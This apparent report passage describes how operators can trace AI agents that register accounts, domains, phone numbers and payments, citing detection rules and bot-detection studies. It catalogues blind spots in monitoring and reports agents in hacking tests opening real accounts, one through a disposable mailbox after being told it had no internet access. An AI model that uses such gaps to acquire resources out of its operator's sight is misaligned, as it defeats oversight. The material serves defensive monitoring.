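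For a narrow task, the operator can write down a baseline of expected hosts beforehand. An agent that updates documentation needs only a handful, which a person could list in a few minutes. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests should have had no internet access, so their baseline for public websites should have been empty. An alert on any successful lookup of a public hostname would have shown that the tests were connected to the internet, without decrypting any traffic. Listing destinations in advance is much harder for an agent told to research a market across the web, so sign-up paths and submissions matter more there.

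### Published rules for dynamic DNS and tunnels

Security teams already have detection rules for dynamic DNS and tunnels, two services that could help an agent establish a public presence. Dynamic DNS gives a fixed name to a machine whose address keeps changing, often for free, so the user doesn't need to buy a domain. A tunnel makes a program behind a firewall reachable from the internet. Attackers use both to stay in contact with computers they have broken into, and the published rules are mostly designed to detect that use.

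Splunk's rule *Detect hosts connecting to dynamic domain providers* compares every DNS lookup with a list of dynamic DNS domains. Splunk, which sells log-search software, describes the list as non-exhaustive and lets users add to it. The rule replaced *Detect web traffic to dynamic domain providers*, which searched web logs and collected full addresses, including paths. The newer rule can work without decrypted traffic, but its results don't show whether a host registered a name or visited one.

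An older rule, quoted in the forum thread *ET INFO DYNAMIC_DNS Query to a Suspicious no-ip Domain*, dates from 2011 and matches any lookup that contains ".no-ip.", after the provider No-IP. The user who quoted it wanted to keep the alert but exempt names that the organisation knew to be legitimate, which is the baseline problem again. Sigma's *Download from Suspicious Dyndns Hosts* searches proxy logs, where a registration would be visible, for downloads of programs and documents. An agent could therefore fill in a dynamic DNS provider's sign-up form without triggering it.

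The rule *Process Initiated Network Connection To Ngrok Domain* (Roth, 2022) matches connections to five families of addresses that ngrok, a popular tunnel service, assigns to its users' tunnels. It detects a computer fetching something through a tunnel, but its list omits ngrok.com, so a visit to that site to open an account produces no alert.

Splunk's *Ngrok Reverse Proxy on Network* has a broader list, which includes hosts under ngrok.com and the gateways that ngrok's program contacts when it starts a tunnel, so it could catch an agent making its private machine reachable from the internet. It groups lookups into 15-minute intervals and labels each lookup, for example as a gateway or a tunnel endpoint. Programmers use ngrok legitimately, and Splunk advises organisations to record who has permission to use it. *Cloudflared Tunnels Related DNS Requests* (Bencherchali, 2023) covers Cloudflare's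 competing service by matching lookups of four domains from Windows machines.

The broadest rule is Elastic's *Connection to Commonly Abused Web Services* (2020), which lists several tunnel services along with dozens of file-sharing, messaging and storage sites. Elastic labels it as noisy. An October 2026 version exempts Chrome in its usual locations and any program that carries a valid signature from Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity or Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. An organisation could therefore run this rule on every Windows machine it owns and get no alert when one of these companies' own desktop programs opens a tunnel.

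These rules are better at detecting when an agent uses a resource than when it registers an account, and none of them checks for a submitted sign-up form. A lookup of a tunnel gateway is still useful to an operator, because it may mean that the agent has already made something reachable from outside.

### Registrations that the rule would miss

Server names are disappearing from part of the traffic that connection logs cover. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard published in March 2026, describes how to hide them. The browser puts the real site's name in an inner message, encrypts that message with a key the hosting provider has published, and wraps it in an outer message that shows only a public name for the provider. Someone watching the network can tell which provider the browser contacted but not which of the provider's sites.

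Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) encrypts the name of the site a client connects to, leaving only an outer name visible to the network. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues monitored 13.4 million domains for *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* and found that 1.1 million of them, or about 8.2%, supported ECH in February 2025. Cloudflare accounted for 99.99% of those domains, and more than a million sites could share a single outer name. If a small registrar is among those sites, the connection log will show Cloudflare's name instead of the registrar's. Roughly one in five Firefox users made an ECH connection on a typical day between April and September 2025.

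The protection is still incomplete. An ordinary, unencrypted name lookup reveals the site's name before the connection starts. Hajda and colleagues tested 150,778 domains that offered the protection, and in 5,207 cases the browser persistently exposed a related name, such as the one for the site's images, while loading the page. OpenSSL, an encryption library that much command-line software uses, did not support the protection in early 2026, so an agent's scripts may reveal server names that its browser hides.

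An operator that controls the agent's machine can avoid most of the gaps that Encrypted Client Hello leaves in its logs. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from July, suggests switching the feature off, sending all lookups through a chosen server, or having that server remove the encryption keys from its answers so that the browser falls back to an unencrypted name. The draft focuses mainly on schools and companies whose users bring their own devices, which is rarely an agent operator's situation. A proxy that decrypts all traffic can still read the requests. One that decrypts only selected sites, to save effort or protect privacy, often selects them by server name, so it may pass a registration through undecrypted if the name is hidden.

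Even with decrypted traffic, the operator can miss registrations made through a programming interface, because the path may contain neither "signup" nor "register". In April, Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could create an account, register a domain and obtain an access key on a user's behalf, without going through its website. The operator can add known interfaces to the list of paths, but has to update it as other companies introduce similar interfaces.

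"Sign in with" buttons cause a similar problem. If an agent signs in to a new service with a Google or GitHub account, the browser goes to Google or GitHub for approval and returns to the service with a code. The service may then create an account without a separate sign-up form, and the requests look almost exactly like those of a returning customer. The invented rule would detect only a new destination. If the Google account is delegated, its own activity records may show that the agent connected a new service to it.

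Large companies also run many services behind one host. A Google account can open a mailbox, a cloud project or a video channel, and the registration page may be the same for each. The proxy log would show that the agent created an account, but the operator would need later requests or the transcript to learn what the account was for. Connection logs contain less detail, so a sign-up and a harmless search can both appear as traffic to Google.

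The operator's logs miss the most when the agent uses a browser hosted by another company. The agent sends instructions such as "click here" or "type this" to the hosting company, whose machine loads the sign-up page and submits the form. The name lookup, bot check and redirect all happen on the hosting company's network. The operator's logs show a long connection to a browser service, which the task may well have required. At best, a decrypting proxy may also record the instructions. To identify the registration, the operator would need those instructions, the agent's transcript or the hosting company's logs.

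## Verification messages, payment attempts and identity checks

A service will usually send a confirmation email when an agent registers, even if the agent uses a browser hosted by another company. If the operator can read the mailbox that receives the email, it can find the account without traffic records. Later steps leave records with other companies, because a card issuer normally logs an attempted payment and an identity-checking company receives the registrant's documents.

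### Confirmation emails

After someone submits a sign-up form, the service typically creates a pending account and emails a random code, which may be inside a link. It activates the account once it receives the same code back. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so if the service allows five guesses, someone who can't read the mailbox has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing the code. A correct code is good evidence that the agent could read the mailbox. An opened link is slightly weaker evidence, because some mail filters open links automatically to check them for malware.

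The sender and subject line often identify the service and the event without the rest of the message. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) lists examples from popular websites. Nintendo's notice has the subject "[Nintendo Account] New sign-in", Yelp's includes the account name, and Airbnb's identifies the browser. Samsung and Synology send theirs from samsung-mail.com and synologynotification.com, so a search limited to each company's main domain would miss them. These are login notices, but welcome and confirmation messages usually look similar.

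An operator can use timing to connect a message to a particular agent. In the invented log above, the agent submitted the registrar's form at 10:05:41. If a message from registrar.example reached one of the agent's mailboxes a few seconds later, the operator could match it to that submission. Even without a traffic log, the operator could use the arrival time to find the relevant part of the transcript.

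Companies already search staff mailboxes to find software accounts that nobody approved. Nudge Security's *How it works* describes a commercial tool that connects to an organisation's Google or Microsoft mail and uses automatic messages from software providers as a record of new accounts. The tool sorts messages into types such as registration, address confirmation and password reset, according to Nudge Security's *The best solution for discovering SaaS sprawl*. It can also extract details such as an Amazon cloud account number or the name of a code repository. Because it reads old mail, it can find accounts that people opened before the organisation installed it.

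An operator could run the same search on the mailboxes its agents use and compare the results with its list of delegated accounts. This would help find two kinds of registration that traffic logs tend to miss. The welcome message arrives regardless of where the browser was running, and many services send one even if the agent used a "Sign in with" button.

The search works only if the message reaches a mailbox the operator can read. Nudge Security acknowledges that its tool does not directly find accounts that employees open with a personal address. Obsidian Security, a competitor, points out that some users never receive a related email. An agent that can read a mailbox can often delete messages from it too, so the operator should also check the mail server's delivery log, which normally records the sender, recipient and time.

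If the agent uses a throwaway mailbox, as Claude Mythos 5 did, the operator won't find the verification message by searching its own mail. Web traffic to the mailbox's host may still show a recognisable sequence, in which the agent opens the mailbox, submits a form on another site, then returns to the mailbox within a minute or two. The message text should also be in the transcript, because the agent has to read it to use the code.

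### Text messages and rented numbers

Services ask for a phone number partly because numbers are harder to collect in bulk than email addresses. Each fake account needs a number and the SIM hardware behind it, as Jon Roozenbeek explains in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Roozenbeek and colleagues built an index of what vendors charge to receive one verification text, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms (*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, 2025).

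In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. In test attempts to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A verified phone number is therefore weak evidence that a person opened the account.

Even a few cents can be an obstacle for an agent with no money, and looking for money creates more evidence. An agent that tries to rent a phone number may leave records of a visit to the vendor's site, a payment attempt and, if the vendor requires an account, another registration. If the agent gets the number, its traffic may also include repeated requests to check for a text. The number will be in the transcript and in the form the agent submitted.

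Some websites offer free phone numbers and publish the texts sent to those numbers. Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code is 0000*, monitored 17,141 of these numbers for a year and collected more than 70 million messages. They could identify the purpose of each text and match messages to over 200 services that require a text to open an account. An operator that finds such a number in a transcript may be able to identify the service and the text's purpose in the same way, if the website still shows the message.

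Phone numbers from companies that sell phone access to software usually carry metadata identifying the provider, and Anton Dek, who co-wrote the Cambridge study, says many platforms have learned to block them. Dek adds that some platforms ban a visitor's network address after a failed registration. If an agent shares its operator's address, the operator might first notice the attempt when the service starts refusing the operator's staff.

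An agent may instead give a phone number that the operator already controls. The verification text then appears in the operator's message records, usually within seconds, and shows which service the agent was trying to join.

### A card payment, step by step

Suppose an agent tries to buy a domain with a company card. The payment normally goes through these steps:

1. The agent enters the card number, expiry date and security code on the registrar's payment page.
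2. The registrar's bank or payment processor sends an authorisation request through the card network to the issuer, the company that provided the card. The request includes the amount, the merchant's name and location, and a four-digit category code for its type of business.
3. The issuer checks that the card is active, that the details match and that there is enough money. It may also apply the cardholder's own spending limits.
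4. The issuer returns an approval with an authorisation code or a decline with an error code. Stripe's *Card authorization explained* puts the whole exchange at a few seconds.
5. If the issuer approves, it sets the money aside until the registrar collects it. The final transaction usually appears a day or two later.

The category code roughly indicates what the agent wanted. In its manual for merchant data, Visa (2025) assigns 4814 to telecommunication services, 4816 to computer network and information services, and 6051 to a group that includes sellers of cryptocurrency. A web host would plausibly fall under 4816, but internet providers do too, so the code alone cannot distinguish payment for a new server from a broadband bill. The merchant's name is more specific. Visa allows 25 characters for it and requires enough information for the cardholder to recognise the business. If a payment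 company collects the money for a smaller seller, both names may appear, separated by an asterisk.

### Declined payments and small test charges

A declined payment can identify a service that the agent tried and failed to buy. In a sample record from Stripe's *The Authorization object*, the issuer declined a charge of $3.82 because the security code was wrong, although the expiry date matched. The record also includes the merchant's name, city and category code. If an agent had made this attempt, the operator would know where and how much it tried to spend, and that it had only some of the card's details.

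A decline for insufficient funds suggests that the agent had usable card details but not enough money. A decline caused by spending controls means that it tried to exceed a limit or pay a type of business that the operator had not allowed. The transcript may not include the reason for a decline, because the payment page often shows only that the payment failed. The merchant may not know the reason either. Stripe's *A complete list of card decline codes* notes that businesses do not always see the exact code.

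Payment records help the operator only when the agent uses the operator's own cards. If the agent finds someone else's card number in a file and tries it, the record goes to that person's bank. If the agent makes up a number, the payment page may reject it before contacting an issuer. In either case, the operator would have to rely on web traffic and the transcript.

A company that offers a free trial may check the customer's card with a charge of zero, known as a card verification. This could be the operator's first financial trace of an agent's new cloud account, but it is easy to miss. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe approves these checks by default if they pass basic security tests, and a business that has issued cards through Stripe must contact support to see them. An agent could therefore use the operator's card to start a free trial without the operator seeing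 anything in its card records. The operator might find out only when the trial ends and the first bill arrives. Visa allows merchants to add "End Trial" to their name on that charge, but does not require it.

A large number of small charges suggests card testing, which criminals use to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* lists the usual signs for merchants: a jump in failed payments, low amounts, and nonsensical customer names and email addresses. Mastercard's *Testing 1, 2, 3 cents* describes watching for many low-value requests in a short time and alerting the banks whose cards are involved. An agent working through a list of card numbers would produce the same pattern, but the merchant and card network would see it before the agent's operator did.

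Some failed payments leave no record with the card programme. Stripe warns that a card network can decline a payment before passing any information to Stripe, and advises businesses to keep their own record of the time, card and merchant. An operator with the agent's transcript should already have these details.

### Virtual cards and cryptocurrency

A virtual card is a card number without a physical card. An operator can give each agent its own, which makes an unexpected purchase much easier to trace. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards that an operator can restrict to certain types of business, limit to a set amount, or cancel automatically after one use. The operator can attach an agent's identifier to the card, and Stripe includes it in the authorisation request along with the amount and the merchant's name and category code. The operator's software then has two seconds to approve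 or decline the payment before Stripe applies the default rules.

An operator that watches only these requests would miss some of the most useful declines. If a payment breaks a spending rule, Stripe declines it without asking the operator. It still sends a separate notice that it has created an authorisation record, so the operator needs to monitor those notices too. For example, Stripe would send one if the agent tried to rent a server with a card limited to airlines and hotels.

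Stripe can also let an agent create cards itself if the operator has enabled this. The new card would still belong to the operator's Stripe account, so the operator could cancel it. But it would be a new means of payment, and an operator that checks only the cards it issued by hand would miss it.

Merchants may eventually have better records of which buyers are agents. Visa argues that merchants should be able to recognise approved agents and identify the consumer each agent represents.

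Unlike a card payment, a cryptocurrency payment doesn't need an issuer's approval. The wallet software signs a transfer with a secret key and sends it to a network of computers, which check it and add it to a public ledger. On Bitcoin, a new block of transfers is added about every ten minutes. The ledger shows the amount, the time and the addresses of the sending and receiving wallets, but no merchant name or category code. The operator would need the transcript, or another record that identifies the receiving address, to learn what the agent bought. A few sellers accept cryptocurrency without requiring an account, so there may be no registration to find.

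Failed cryptocurrency payments are harder to find than declined card payments. If a Bitcoin wallet is empty, its software normally does not create the transfer, so nothing reaches the public ledger. The only evidence may be an error message on the agent's machine.

Buying cryptocurrency with a card leaves more evidence. In Visa's examples, the company making the exchange first verifies the customer's identity, then takes the card details and the address of the wallet that will receive the cryptocurrency. It therefore holds a record connecting a named person, a card and a wallet. The card issuer sees only the card payment.

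### What identity checks collect

Formal identity checks (KYC) began in banking. In the United States, banks must collect at least a customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number before opening an account, according to Moody's *KYC in context*. The UK extended its rules in 2019 to cryptocurrency exchanges and to companies that hold wallets for their customers. The EU is now trying to make checks more consistent. *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026) describes draft standards that would set common rules for identity documents, official electronic identities and other ways of checking customers online.

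The German cloud company Hetzner now checks new customers' documents and selfies with software from the identity-checking firm iDenfy, according to The Paypers' *Hetzner integrates iDenfy KYC for cloud onboarding verification*. The software compares the customer's face with the document, checks that a live person is in front of the camera, and tests whether the document is genuine. It sends irregular cases to human reviewers. iDenfy reports 99.8% accuracy, but the announcement does not give separate rates for impostors accepted and honest customers rejected, which are needed to judge how well the check keeps agents out.

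Every model failed the much simpler identity check in RepliBench, though those models are now old. A failed check on a real service would still leave useful evidence. The agent would have uploaded at least one image, and photographs are large enough that even a connection log might show unusually heavy traffic to the company running the check. The images would show whether the agent used the operator's documents, somebody else's or invented ones.

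Some AI companies have also started checking identities, which matters for an agent that needs to pay for its own model use. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government document and a live selfie. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* reports that the verification company Persona stores the images and that users can retry if a check fails. When Anthropic updated its privacy policy in June, a spokesperson said the change concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

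Signs of automation during an identity check do not show that an agent is acting for itself. Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction* reports that 44% of cryptocurrency firms and 31% of firms in other sectors had seen AI-assisted or automated activity by customers during verification, according to a survey by Regula, which sells identity checks. A Regula executive noted that an agent may be acting legitimately for a customer. To tell whether it is, the firm would need to know who had authorised the agent.

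### Rules for cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to run a "Customer Identification Program" to identify and report foreign customers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains that providers would also have to report certain transactions in which foreign customers could train large AI models. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal covered proxy services, content delivery networks and domain name resolution as well as rented servers.

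The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 blog post from a company that sells identity checks, still treats the final rule as unpublished, with providers expected to have a year to comply after publication. For now, whether an agent faces an identity check at a US cloud company probably depends mostly on that company's policy.

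### Rules for domain registrants

European rules on domain names have changed more. Article 28 of the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires registries, which run domain endings such as .de, and registrars, which sell names under them, to keep complete and accurate data about domain holders. Each EU country implements this through its own law. Denmark's took effect in July 2025, and an order with further duties for registrars followed in January 2026, according to Punktum.dk, which runs .dk. Germany's law came in December 2025. Austria's took effect on 1 October 2026, according to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*.

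Identity checks for domain registration still vary widely. *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*, from the Dutch registry SIDN, notes that Danish residents must use their national electronic identity to register a .dk domain, while people elsewhere go through other checks. For .com and .org, the registrar emails the registration data to the registrant for confirmation. Realtime Register's *NIS-2 and Article 28 status update* says email validation for these endings dates from 2013. Registering a .com domain may therefore leave only a confirmation email as evidence.

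Germany's .de registry now requires a phone number and runs an automatic risk assessment whenever someone registers a domain or changes its owner, according to IP Twins' *NIS2 for domain name managers* (2026). The new checks can interrupt automated purchases, so a script that could register a domain on its own a year ago may now stop and wait for a person. webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026) reports that Openprovider, which supplies domains to resellers, warned them that the verification requirements "may break your existing code".

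### Where each step leaves a record

Failed attempts matter because they show what the agent was looking for. For example, a declined payment to a company that rents phone numbers suggests that the agent wanted to open an account with another service, and the transcript may include that service's name. The table shows where an operator could look for each kind of attempt and how quickly the evidence would normally appear.

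| Step | Who holds the record | How soon it appears | Trace of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a mailbox the operator can read | Operator's mail system and the service | Seconds to minutes | The message, if the service sent one before the attempt failed |
| Email to a throwaway mailbox | Mailbox host and the service; operator has web traffic and the transcript | Traffic appears immediately | Visits to the mailbox's site |
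| Text to the operator's number | Phone provider, operator and the service | Usually seconds | The text, even if the agent never enters the code |
| Text to a rented or public number | Number's provider and the service; operator has web traffic and the transcript | Traffic appears immediately | Visits to the provider, and any declined payment |
| Payment with the operator's card | Issuer, merchant and operator's card account | Seconds; final charge in a day or two | Usually a decline with a reason, but some declines leave no record with the issuer |
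| Zero-amount check of the operator's card | Issuer and merchant; operator may need to request access | Seconds, if visible | May be invisible to the operator |
| Payment with someone else's card | That card's issuer and the merchant | Seconds | A decline may reach the issuer; operator has web traffic and the transcript |
| Bitcoin transfer | Public ledger and the wallet software | About ten minutes for a typical confirmation | Often only an error on the agent's machine |
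| Identity check | Checking company and sometimes the service | Minutes, or longer with human review | Usually the submitted images and a rejection; operator may see the upload |

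## What service providers and public records show

A service has a record of every account opened with it, including any that an agent opened using a hosted browser and a disposable email address. But it has only a few seconds to decide whether to accept a new customer.

### Scoring a new registration

At sign-up, a registrar or code host typically records the visitor's network address and details of the browser, such as its version, screen size and fonts. It may also record how quickly the visitor filled in the form, the domain of the email address, and how many other accounts came from the same network that day. Each signal has innocent explanations. A university can produce dozens of sign-ups from one address, and a password manager can fill in a form almost instantly.

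Many providers therefore combine the signals into a risk score and require extra checks from registrants who score badly. *Arkose Protect*, an older documentation page from the code host GitLab, describes one such system. Low-risk visitors notice nothing, while suspicious ones must solve a puzzle. Depending on the score, GitLab may also require up to three stages of identity verification.

Providers can miss even bulk registration, which should be easier to spot than a single account. In June 2025, somebody opened more than 250 accounts on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry of Python software. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025), the first account appeared on 9 June, another 46 followed within three hours on 11 June, and 207 more within four hours on 24 June, or about one every 70 seconds. The accounts then published 1,525 projects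 with no code in them.

PyPI's administrators learned of the campaign on 8 July, two weeks after the largest batch, when a user reported that an AI model had recommended a project that did not exist. They suspected a rehearsal for an attack, disabled the accounts and stopped accepting inbox.ru addresses. PyPI's *inbox.ru Domain Prohibition Follow-up* (2025) explains that the company that owns inbox.ru then contacted PyPI, and that the company's own security team had opened the accounts, hoping to prevent attacks on its systems through outside software. PyPI lifted the ban. The sign-up times correctly indicated that one party was opening accounts in bulk, but not who it was or why, and an agent that opens only one account would not produce a burst of sign-ups at all.

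### Disposable email addresses

PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) lists the registry's other defences, including CAPTCHAs, email verification and rate limits. It describes blocking "throw-away" email domains as among the most effective. PyPI checks each new address against a public list, *disposable email domains*, and a private list that its administrators update when they discover abuse.

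Anyone adding a domain to the public list must show where people can generate a disposable address on it. This helps keep ordinary email providers off the list, but it also means a new disposable domain works until somebody reports it. Claude Mythos 5 opened its PyPI account with an address from a disposable provider that PyPI had not blocked, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

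Blocklists are also weak against people who own a domain, because they can create as many addresses on it as they like. blendOS (2025), a Linux project that runs its own code host, found bots registering this way under generic names and copying any repositories they could. It had already tried Google's reCAPTCHA, and it could not filter by address pattern because some real users had similar addresses. It therefore switched to an allowlist of approved email domains. This blocks unknown disposable domains and the bots' own domains, but also people who run their own mail. An agent with a mailbox at a large, approved provider would still get through.

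### Telling agents from people

In 2026, several research groups measured how well a website can recognise an AI agent. They had agents fill in forms and do similar tasks on test pages, so their error rates are only a rough guide to those on a real sign-up page.

Most bot detectors sort visitors into humans and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors of this kind and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Three of the detectors classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. The fourth detected every session, but the researchers considered it brittle because it relied on incidental features, such as missing scroll events. When they added a third category for agents, their detectors missed none of the agent sessions.

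The conditions favoured the detectors because every agent session used the same browser-automation software and the researchers had simulated the bots. They also found that the detectors recognised the automation software rather than anything about the AI's decisions, so an ordinary script using that software might look like an agent. One of the three-category detectors misclassified about 1.5% of human sessions, which would affect about 150 people a day at a service with 10,000 daily human sign-ups.

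How reliably a website can recognise an agent depends on the data it uses. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to submit a short form on test sites, and some of the agents passed every bot defence in the study. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell agents, ordinary automation tools and people apart. It was right 60% of the time using network information, 45% using the fingerprint of the encrypted connection, 93% using browser details, and 99% using all three. Network addresses are a poor guide because an agent running on somebody's laptop uses that person's connection. The human visits came from only two computers, so the classifier would probably make more mistakes with real customers, who use a wider variety of browsers.

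Websites can also record behaviour. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, compared seven agents with 56 students on three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They report results as F1 scores, where

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The classifier's score combines the share of its identifications that were correct and the share of actual cases it found for each type of visitor, with 1 being perfect. It scored 0.82 with browser details and 0.999 with behaviour, meaning typing, scrolling and mouse movements. On a task it had not seen in training, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but adding browser details raised it above 0.93. A provider would therefore do better to train a classifier on its own sign-up page than to use one trained elsewhere.

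Registration may also be over too quickly for a classifier to recognise an agent reliably. Wang and colleagues' classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with both kinds of evidence, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy in distinguishing six agents, people and traditional crawlers, but an F1 score only a little above 0.6 after three requests. In the invented log above, the agent made three requests to the registrar between opening the form and reaching the confirmation page.

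It may be possible to identify the model behind an agent as well. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, replaced the usual bot check with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. Asked 20 times to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna always picked the giraffe and Kimi K2.6 always picked the lion. The researchers recorded how often each model m gives each answer, then looked for the model that makes an agent's answers a₁, …, aₙ most likely:

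L(m) = P(a₁ | m) × P(a₂ | m) × … × P(aₙ | m).

Ten questions were enough to identify the right model out of 25 with 99% accuracy. Yan and colleagues present this as a privacy and security risk, because a malicious site could tailor its attack to the model. Identifying the model is of limited use for tracing an account, because many people may run agents on the same one.

### Agents that identify themselves

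An agent's developer can save websites the guesswork by having the agent sign its requests. The leading proposal is Web Bot Auth, which Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out in a draft internet standard. It works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address in the request.
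3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A provider could still use it to recognise a returning agent and, if something went wrong, to decide which company to contact. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script could use an agent's signed identity, much as a program can use a person's password.

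Signing is voluntary, and an agent can switch web addresses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six products sent traffic that looked like an ordinary Chrome user's, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots fully blocked only one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, probably because that agent identifies itself.

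Some proposals would deliberately give websites less information. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a way to separate wanted bots from unwanted ones without linking a request to a particular sender. This would protect users' privacy but make an unexpected account harder to trace.

The sign-up system that Cloudflare launched in April links accounts to people instead. A user logs in to Stripe, which confirms their identity to Cloudflare, and Cloudflare opens an account for them if they don't have one. The agent never sees the card number, and by default it can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. An account opened this way is easy to trace to a customer and is probably a delegated account.

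### A new domain in public records

Suppose the agent in the invented log uses its registrar account to buy a .com name and put a website on it. The registrar's private records connect the name to the account, the payment and the network address. The registrar sends the name to the .com registry, which adds the name to its database within seconds.

Anyone who knows a registered domain name can look it up through RDAP, which has largely replaced WHOIS for registration data. The reply normally includes the domain's creation time, registrar and name servers, the machines that answer lookups for it. People who don't know the name can search the zone file, which lists the active names under an ending such as .com. Registries for .com and most other generic endings release a new copy every day, but many country registries do not share theirs.

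The website will normally need a security certificate too. Certificate authorities submit new ones to public logs because the major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. Each entry lists the names the certificate covers, so these logs may reveal a new site before the next zone file does.

Passive DNS is a historical record of domain name lookups. Security companies collect the answers that pass through participating lookup servers and store the addresses each name has pointed to, so a domain that nobody visits may never appear.

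| Record | What it contains | Usual delay | Why a domain might be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar's account records | Customer details, payment, network address | None | Not public |
| RDAP | Creation time, registrar, name servers | Seconds to minutes | Some country registries offer only WHOIS or limited data |
| Zone file | Domain and name servers | Up to about a day | No name servers, or removed before the next daily copy |
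| Certificate logs | Names on the certificate, issuer, dates | Usually minutes; sometimes up to a day | No certificate, or one that covers only a parent domain |
| Passive DNS | Names, addresses, dates seen | Minutes to never | Nobody looked it up through a participating server |

### Free subdomains and tunnel addresses

An agent can get a public address without buying a domain. Many hosting companies give customers a free name under their own domain, such as project.host.example, and tunnel services assign similar addresses. The company can create these names without involving a registrar or registry, so an RDAP lookup returns only the company's own registration, which may be years old, and the registry's zone file does not change.

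The certificate logs may not change either, because one wildcard certificate can cover every name directly beneath host.example. Passive DNS might record the new name if somebody visits it. Otherwise, the evidence is in the hosting company's customer records and the agent operator's logs. These domain records don't help if the agent posts on somebody else's site, such as a public wiki.

### Linking a domain to an agent

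If the operator finds the domain name in the transcript, an RDAP lookup can confirm within minutes that the purchase went through. If the operator has only a traffic log, it can search for names that the same registrar registered at about the same time. People register roughly 100,000 .com and .net names a day, or about 70 a minute, so the list could be long unless the registrar is small.

Someone without access to the operator's records has much less evidence. RDAP replies usually omit the registrant's name and email address, or show those of a privacy service. The details the registrar holds may be false, although the European rules described above should make false details harder to submit. The registrar can see which account and card were used to pay for the domain, and may disclose this to police. But even an accurate name does not show whether the customer or an agent filled in the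 form.

Public records are better at linking domains to one another. If passive DNS shows two names on the same small server and one belongs to an agent, the other is worth investigating. The link is weak evidence if the server hosts thousands of unrelated sites. A domain's age is also weak evidence because, as Chiao and Gibbs acknowledge, legitimate services start on new domains too. They recommend combining age with the history of the network address and the reputation of the hosting company.

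If an agent registers accounts with an email address on its own domain and nobody renews the domain, a stranger can buy it, receive the agent's mail and reset the accounts' passwords. PyPI (2025) now checks for expired domains to prevent such takeovers, and between early June and mid-August 2025 it withdrew verification from more than 1,800 email addresses.

### The 174,000 names in GoDaddy's agent registry

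Public records also contain many agents that people have registered for ordinary purposes. Lowe, in *The AI Agent Attack Surface Is Growing*, reports the security company ZeroFox's 2026 count of AI agents in public directories. The largest directory was the Agent Name Service, run by the registrar GoDaddy, with 174,000 names. About 163,500 were under helpagent.club, which appears to be a free domain that GoDaddy provides for agents. Helpagent.club and agenthost.club together accounted for about 99.5% of the names.

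Each agent on helpagent.club has its own subdomain, made up of the word "support" and a long random identifier. The .club zone file therefore needs only two entries for some 173,000 agents, so someone watching for new domains would miss nearly all of them.

The directory is public, but it grew from about 95,000 names to 150,000 in three weeks in June, or around 2,600 a day. A listing shows that somebody gave an agent a name, but does not show whether the agent signed itself up. It also does not reliably show whose agent it is, because verification is optional. Lowe found listings that appeared to impersonate the payment service Zelle, the US tax authority and several banks. Listing is voluntary too, so an agent trying to get away from its operator would have little reason to appear there. If one did, it would be hard to spot among thousands of new customer-support assistants.

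## Two incidents disclosed in summer 2026, account by account

In the two best-documented cases of AI agents opening real accounts, the operators found the evidence in their own records, not through public directories or bot detectors. Anthropic searched old test transcripts, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) followed up a network alert. The agents in both cases were working on hacking exercises and opened accounts as a step towards finishing them.

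### Claude Mythos 5 and the Python package registry

In Anthropic's exercise, a "capture the flag" challenge, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machines. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic's September assessment numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881, so readers can follow the registration almost step by step.

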